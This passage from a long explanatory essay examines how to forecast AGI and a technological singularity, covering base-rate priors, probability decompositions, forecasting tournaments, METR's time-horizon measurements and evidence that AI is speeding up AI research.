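If early years count for less because people made less progress in them, recent years should perhaps count for more. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent rise in the total research effort devoted to AI so far. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11 per cent a year, against 4.3 per cent for American research in general. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 ordinary years and the 16 years to 2036 as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when counting calendar years.

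He also tried a 1 per cent rise in the largest amount of computing power that anyone had used to develop an AI system. This gave higher figures still, because he expected computing to become cheaper and developers to spend more on it. His forecasts for AGI by 2036, made at the end of 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
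| A 1% rise in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the most computing used | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three definitions, gave a 10 per cent initial weight to AGI being impossible, and settled on an 8 per cent probability of AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. With more extreme inputs, the 2100 probability could be as low as 5 per cent or as high as 35 per cent.

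The computing figures depend on a forecast of spending, which could be wrong. Davidson's central assumption was that the most expensive training run, in which an AI system learns from data, would cost $1 billion by 2036. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organization RAND, already treats runs costing $10 billion or more as the next important test of whether larger systems keep getting better. If developers reach that level well before 2036, the model's trials will happen sooner than Davidson assumed. More of the probability would then fall in the next few years, and less would remain for later if those trials failed.

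The chance of success also probably changes from trial to trial. AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, when researchers had more to build on. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. Requiring more achievements raised the forecast for 2036, from 4.2 per cent with one to 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. The forecast rose because he had fixed the chance of success in the first century of research at about 25 per cent, so making early success less likely moved probability into later decades. Someone who thinks that needing a hundred achievements makes AGI harder overall should also lower the 25 per cent, which could make the forecast much smaller.

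A bigger limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out of the model how good AI systems are, so a year of rapid improvement and a year of stagnation count as the same failure. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowered his forecast for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent. As systems improve, the same omission makes the figures too low. He meant the model as a starting point for people who would then look at the evidence it leaves out.

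### Breaking a forecast into steps

AGI might arrive without causing a singularity, so a forecast of one isn't a forecast of the other. Michael Nielsen, the physicist who had argued in 1998 that prediction requires only unequal probabilities, later proposed a way to connect them. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, split Vinge's idea into three events:

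- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

If C can happen only after B, and B only after A, then:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen suggested a range that a reasonable person could choose from for each of the three probabilities, rather than arguing for particular values. The ranges were 0.1 to 0.9 for the first two and 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2 per cent, and multiplying the highest gives 73 per cent. With narrower ranges for people of moderate views, he got roughly 1 to 50 per cent.

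Nielsen excluded values such as 0.01 and 0.99 because he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify them. Someone who gives human-level AI a 1 per cent chance is implicitly claiming to know what stands in its way, while giving it 99 per cent means claiming to know that nothing does and ignoring the chance that civilization suffers a major setback first. Nielsen cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

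Splitting the question makes it easier to see where people disagree and lets a forecaster combine methods. The 17 per cent from the semi-informative prior estimates the chance of something close to event A by 2100. Combining it with Nielsen's moderate ranges for the other two steps gives a 1 to 11 per cent chance of a singularity by then.

But his limits depend on how many steps he chose. If a reasonable person can never give any step a probability above 0.9, three steps cap the answer at 73 per cent. Splitting each step into three would cap it at 39 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed. Forecasters have to give smaller steps higher probabilities, and people who are wary of high probabilities may not raise them enough.

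Multiplying probabilities also misleads when people treat connected events as independent. In early 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet that the American economy would stay "normal" until February 2029 (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). He would win only if all 17 of his conditions held, such as unemployment no higher than 18 per cent. A commenter on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, noted that traders gave each condition a chance of 87 to 92 per cent. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be between 9 and 24 per cent. Traders on the market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put his chance of winning at 61 per cent. The higher figure makes sense because whatever kept unemployment low would probably keep most of the other measures normal too.

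Similarly, if people build human-level AI, some obstacles to intelligence will have turned out to be smaller than sceptics expected. Forecasters should estimate the probability of rapid self-improvement on the assumption that human-level AI already exists, and that probability may be much higher than it looks today.

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps also gives the chance of only one route to a singularity. Vinge listed the biological improvement of human brains as another way to reach superhuman intelligence, and Hanson argued that machines could greatly speed up growth without being more intelligent than people. If Nielsen's route has an 8 per cent chance of succeeding and an independent route has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 13 per cent.

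### Is this century special?

Some people object to any substantial probability of a singularity soon, because it would make the present an extraordinary time to be alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present "the hinge of history", meaning that it will have an exceptional effect on how well the rest of history goes. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) argues that this is probably false, because if civilization lasts a very long time, an enormous number of other periods could be the most influential. MacAskill thought an argument for such an unlikely conclusion was more likely to be mistaken than right.

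Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition of "influential" was ambiguous in important ways, and criticized both of his main arguments. A low prior for the hinge of history also does not necessarily imply a low prior for a singularity. A century could contain a singularity without being the most influential one, for example if nobody alive at the time could affect how it turned out.

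Karnofsky took the objection seriously because it had been his own first reaction. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he suggested that when people call a claim "too wild", they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google may have good arguments, but very few start-ups become companies like Google. That comparison sets a burden of proof that the details of the case have to overcome.

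He gave a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century, a figure he reached by combining three estimates. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at about two-thirds. He then gave at least a 50 per cent chance that people would soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilization across the galaxy.

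The burden of proof for this claim depends on how many centuries people count. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. But Karnofsky pointed out that people who expect such a long future must also think they live near its beginning, when events may have unusually large effects. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a galaxy-wide civilization begins within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it begins.

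That is still far below his own estimate. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 20 per cent, someone needs evidence that is about 250 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Eight independent clues, each twice as likely to appear if the claim is true, would be enough. But arguments about the future usually share assumptions, so eight arguments may amount to only two or three independent clues.

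Forecasting transformative AI alone requires much less evidence. Karnofsky started from the semi-informative prior of 20 per cent by 2100. Raising that to two-thirds requires evidence that is eight times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. Three independent clues, each twice as likely if he is right, would be enough.

### One lifetime in 300,000 years

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), deBoer made a blunter version of the argument from special times. He took the span of human existence to be 300,000 years and asked how likely a 100-year lifetime was to overlap with its most important period. He gave the share as 0.33 per cent, though it is actually 0.03 per cent. He named the principle after Copernicus, who showed that the Earth has no special place in the universe, and thought people should assume their own time has no special place in history unless they have extraordinary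 evidence. He also suspected that people exaggerate the importance of their times because they want to be important themselves.

Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* by distinguishing three kinds of events. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so the 0.03 per cent figure is right for them. The birth of a great playwright is more likely when more people are alive, and about 7 per cent of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. New technologies arrive with technological and economic progress, most of which is recent. The invention of nuclear weapons, for example, was more likely in the twentieth century than in a century of the Stone Age.

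Alexander estimated that about 15 per cent of all progress, in proportional terms, had happened during deBoer's life. Hanson had defined a singularity as a change as large as the start of farming or industry. There have been two such changes, so Alexander doubled the 15 per cent to get a prior of about 30 per cent that one would occur in one lifetime.

This figure is probably too high. One of the measures behind it was world output, which had tripled in deBoer's lifetime. Alexander counted this tripling as 20 per cent of all proportional growth, which would be true if output had tripled five times in total. But Hanson counted about 26 doublings since the early hunting era, and a tripling is about 6 per cent of that growth. Two changes spread over that much growth give a prior of about 12 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the rest of a lifetime will contain as much progress as the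 part already lived.

DeBoer argued that progress had slowed sharply since about 1970, and that recent inventions mattered much less than electricity or sanitation. If so, a modern lifetime should count for less, but not for as little as one in the Stone Age. A prior of 12 per cent is still hundreds of times higher than 0.03 per cent. His suspicion about motives is a stronger point, because it is a reason to check the arguments for a singularity more carefully, though it doesn't show how likely one is.

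Alexander also stressed that priors are "easy-come, easy-go". Only about 0.05 per cent of people are born in Los Angeles, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be nearly certain that they were. One clear observation can overturn even a tiny prior, so deBoer's demand for extraordinary evidence is easier to meet than it sounds, if the evidence is that clear.

### Are these numbers good enough for governments?

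In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle, and they don't object to academics or companies estimating them. But a government that limits people's freedom has to justify this to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so with a number that has no sound basis.

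A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good track record. For asteroid strikes, forecasters have the first two. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI has no suitable past cases and no such theory. Track records don't help either, because someone who forecasts elections well can still greatly overestimate the probability of very rare events without anyone being able to tell.

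That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely between people. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and forecasting specialists spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave a figure at least a hundred times lower.

Much of this also applies to the priors for AGI. Davidson set several of his inputs by intuition and said that other people would get different results. But his low and high figures for 2100 differ by a factor of seven, not a hundred. Extinction requires several steps after AGI, and uncertainty about each one widens the range. The argument is therefore stronger against probabilities of extinction than of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider forecasts of AI milestones more achievable, if the forecaster defines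 the milestone clearly.

A reader replied that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about something with no precedent. They want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high.

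A more general reply is that people who make decisions can't avoid acting as if they had a probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if a singularity occurred. It is worth buying if the chance of a singularity is above 2 per cent. A government that turns it down because a singularity is too unlikely is acting as if the chance is below 2 per cent, even if no one has estimated it. This doesn't answer the point about legitimacy, since the government still owes people an explanation, whether it takes the precaution or does nothing.

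Bets can make such implied probabilities visible. In August 2026 MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and his partner Andrew Ho $60,000 against $240,000 that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, would rise at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year, at some point before the end of 2033. The terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), exclude a rebound from a recession and count only humans in the population. At these odds, the bet is fair if MacAskill's side has a 20 per cent chance of winning. His side presumably thinks the chance is higher, and Moll's side presumably thinks it is lower. We can't tell from the bet how much higher or lower, and growth this fast could fall well short of a singularity.

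Sarma and colleagues suggest relying less on exact figures. Military planners argue about how likely a particular war is, but they prepare for it without waiting to agree. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for AGI the same way, by preparing for scenarios that are plausible and would have serious consequences. They add that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance is of little use to a government unless it also knows how its own actions would change that chance. This is good advice, but planners have limited money and still need at least rough probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to spend it on.

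### What a prior can rule out

Rough priors are most useful for challenging extreme confidence. For someone to put the chance of AGI by 2100 below 1 per cent using Davidson's formula, with years counted from 1956, N would have to be more than 7,000. That would mean that in 1956 AGI was as likely as not to take more than 7,000 years, which is hard to defend given how quickly other fields have reached ambitious goals.

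They could instead argue that AGI is impossible, but they would need to be very sure of it. Someone who began with a 50 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise accepted a first-year chance of 1 in 300, should still put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 7.5 per cent.

These calculations don't support extreme confidence that AGI will arrive by 2100 either. Laplace's rule starts with a probability that is far too high, yet it gives only a 51 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 when the count begins in 1956, and 73 per cent when it begins in 2000. Anyone who is 99 per cent sure must be relying on evidence about AI itself.

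Forecasters may be right to move far from a prior when they consider other evidence, because the prior doesn't measure how strong that evidence is. Suppose two people start with probabilities of 1 per cent and 17 per cent that AGI is coming this century. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if AGI is coming than if it isn't should move them to about 17 per cent and 80 per cent, which still leaves them far apart. Evidence that is a thousand times more likely should move them to 91 per cent and 99.5 per cent, and their starting points will hardly matter.

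## How have baselines and forecasters done on AI progress so far?

Nobody can score a forecast of a singularity until one happens or the deadline passes. But people have made many shorter-term forecasts about AI, such as how well the best system will do on a certain test by a certain year. Enough of those years have passed to compare the forecasts with the results and with a simple baseline's predictions.

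### The 2022 tournament

The largest such comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and forecasting specialists disagreed widely about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

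Four of the forecasting questions were about AI performance on tests. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY contains reading questions about long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

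| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise of this kind proves little, since events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3 per cent happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to put down to chance. If the outcomes had been independent, the probability of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. But better language models raised scores on all of these tests, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

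The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median superforecaster predicted that they would capture 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but they captured only 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their lead on the AI questions may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology.

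Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Participants' accuracy on these questions was not correlated with their views on the long-term risks.

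### Which baselines failed?

The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* explains why a record like this can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who always says "zero" will have a better record than one who correctly says "2 per cent", and there is a 36 per cent chance that it won't happen in the first 50 years. Three years of good results for a no-change rule are therefore very weak evidence that nothing large is about to change.

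The no-change rule failed on the AI questions. Trend extrapolation had a better chance on the three benchmarks because they had earlier scores to extend. But no AI system had won an Olympiad gold medal before, so forecasters had no trend in medals to extrapolate, and both the base rate and the no-change forecast implied that AI would fail again. A forecaster could have foreseen the medal only by using a related trend, such as scores on easier mathematics, or by taking an inside view of how the systems were improving.

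Sempere also suspects that good short-range forecasters learn habits that may not work over longer periods, such as expecting slower change than other people do. In the tournament, expecting slower change would have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts even worse. No general rule about how fast technology moves could have corrected both errors, so the forecasters needed to treat fast and slow technologies differently, for example by extrapolating each trend separately.

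The Olympiad question soon looked easy. By late 2026, AI had helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The next large batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 per cent.

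### When do researchers and forecasters expect AGI?

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 of them gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The corresponding date in the 2022 survey was 2060, so the estimate moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which gave the researchers a good reason to change their minds.

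The wording of the question mattered even more. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, and their combined answer in 2023 was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the dates should be 69 years apart. A survey like this may show which way opinion is moving, but the year it gives deserves little trust.

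The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. It publishes new forecasts about once a month. Some questions resolve within months, so the institute can score the forecasts, and it repeats others to see how the same people's opinions change.

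The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from its April and May 2026 survey round. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

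The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who holds both median views gives AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent) and a 20 per cent chance by 2039. Even so, 80 per cent by 2100 is far above the 20 per cent that Davidson reached without considering how good AI systems are.

Panelists also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 24 per cent chance to level 9, which includes farming, and 11 per cent to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. In effect, they gave at least a 35 per cent chance to a singularity in Hanson's sense within 14 years, compared with the superforecasters' 31.5 per cent. These numbers are higher than the 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, possibly because they are averages, which a few very confident people can raise, while the AGI figures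 are medians.

### A percentage that was not a probability

An earlier question from the panel caused a dispute in late 2025. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. At first the institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one a 28 per cent chance.

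But the institute had asked what percentage of the panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Critics pointed out that a person may expect a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote and be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who thinks that 30 per cent of colleagues will pick the slow scenario should answer "30 per cent", however confident the panelist is in that guess. The institute accepted the point and corrected its report.

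Critics also objected that panelists could not choose less progress than the slow scenario, which already included AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. A co-author of the report replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. This answers the logical objection, but panelists may still take the label as a hint about what counts as normal. The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion about votes because it asks directly for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

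### How METR measures AI progress

Scores are hard to compare across tests and can't rise above 100 per cent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon.

METR pays skilled programmers to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

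p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. If β is 1, the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 25 minutes.

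The horizon refers to human working time, and the AI system usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who already knows it.

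From 2019 to early 2025, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* calls the gains "startlingly regular" and counts eight doublings between GPT-4's four-minute horizon and the 17 hours that AI could manage in April 2026. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so each doubling took four to five months on average.

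The rate of growth is better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number would not change the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at recent rates it would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by five or six months.

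Time-horizon estimates become much less reliable when a model can do nearly all the test tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

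### Forecasts that were too high and too low

Time horizons let people check their forecasts within months. Some of the boldest forecasts came from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. In one of the group's models, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Commenters on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noticed that the model put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August. The scenario also had AI scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75 per cent.

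In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, perhaps even a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt found that progress had sped up only moderately. The horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the longer run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

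In 2026 the errors went the other way. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March the forecast looked much too low and more than 100 hours seemed a better guess, if a horizon that long could still be measured.

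The panel made a similar mistake with the 80 per cent horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when its survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had come in under three weeks.

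The experts' forecast was almost exactly what the old trend implied. With a doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, after 1.2 doublings. At the 2025 rate of a doubling every 135 days, it would grow to about 5.5 hours, after nearly two doublings. The forecast from a trend baseline therefore depends on which period is used to estimate the trend, which is a smaller version of the reference class problem.

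Panelists also underestimated progress in programming contests. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers added only two to the problems AI could already solve. With so few problems, two more correct answers raise the score by 13 percentage points.

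The steepest curve is still not necessarily the best baseline. Extending the five-hour horizon of November 2025 at the 2025 doubling rate gives about ten hours for April 2026. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos that month, so the projection was too low, but by a fairly small margin given how uncertain these estimates are. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that Mythos was close to the earlier trend on a broader index of AI capabilities, and that a 50% success rate is little guide to whether people can rely on a system.

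### Do the benchmarks describe real work?

In November 2026 METR published a new evaluation with much longer tasks and some that a computer can't mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR had them design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

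AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

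In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the famous trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam estimates the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting the models' scores on a general capability index into METR's measure gives a horizon of almost nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure. If that conversion is roughly right, the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours on METR's tasks was far too low, though anyone who applied it to everyday research would have been far too optimistic.

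A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by less than two years if both horizons grew at the 2025 rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the horizon on real tasks is growing much more slowly. OpenAI's figures support this at an 80 per cent success rate but not at 50 per cent. A curve of METR's type, fitted to the two success rates for each month, puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because agents still failed at many short tasks even as they got much better at long ones. These estimates are rough, since each curve has just two points.

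A trend baseline may therefore predict benchmark scores well but still be a poor forecast of when AI can do research without people. To forecast that, forecasters also need to know how reliable AI has to be before people can stop checking its work.

### A steep trend or the start of a singularity?

A trend baseline captures exponential growth on a benchmark, however steep, because every doubling takes the same time. Such growth is therefore not in itself evidence of a singularity. An intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling time as AI improved, as in the hyperbolic equation for economic growth. METR compared exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

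A steep trend can still bring AI to the point where a loop could begin. A working month is about 170 hours, which is between three and four doublings beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure. If the 2025 rate continued, AI would be able to do tasks that take people a working month about 15 months after April 2026, at least on METR's kind of task. The trend gives a date for that ability but can't show how fast progress would be afterwards.

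There is now some evidence that progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own capability index (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours, was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

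Staff who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if that is true, the overall effect could be much smaller. If half of the work goes 12 times faster and the other half no faster, the whole goes about 1.8 times faster. The next doubling of the pace would then have to come mostly from the half that AI hasn't sped up.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning about the cause from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The change is also much less clear without unreleased models. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the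 economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Higher spending or catching up could also have produced this acceleration, so suppose a forecaster thinks it was only three times as likely if a self-reinforcing loop had begun as if it hadn't. If they had given a loop a 20 per cent chance before the report, they should now give it about 43 per cent. Most forecasters had expected less acceleration. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how several prominent forecasters moved their dates for highly capable AI closer after the report. These new dates are inside views that nobody can score yet.

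METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had already surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters about such a loop in 2025. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently AI uses it. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Anthropic's figure of 1.9 doesn't settle the question, because it comes from one company, covers one year and uses a different measure.

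The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed once they supposed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, with medians of 20.5 and 18 per cent respectively. AI could also reach that level through an ordinary exponential trend, so success at such projects would show only that a loop was possible. To show that a loop was under way, the pace of progress would have to keep rising as the models improved, without a matching rise in spending.

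## How should forecasts of other things allow for a possible singularity?

Most long-range forecasts are about something other than AI, such as how many pensioners a government will have to support in 2060 or how high a sea wall needs to be in 2100. A singularity could make these forecasts wrong. Few forecasters have a firm view on whether one is coming, but they can still allow for it by making one forecast for a world with a singularity and another for a world without, then weighting each by its probability.

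### Mixing two forecasts

A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens. If s is the probability of a singularity before the date in question, the probability of an event X is:

P(X) = s × P(X given a singularity) + (1 − s) × P(X otherwise)

Suppose a demographer publishes a range for a country's future population, and the range has a 90 per cent chance of being right if there is no singularity. After a singularity, the chance would be only 20 per cent. If s is 30 per cent, the range has a 69 per cent chance of being right:

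0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 90% = 69%

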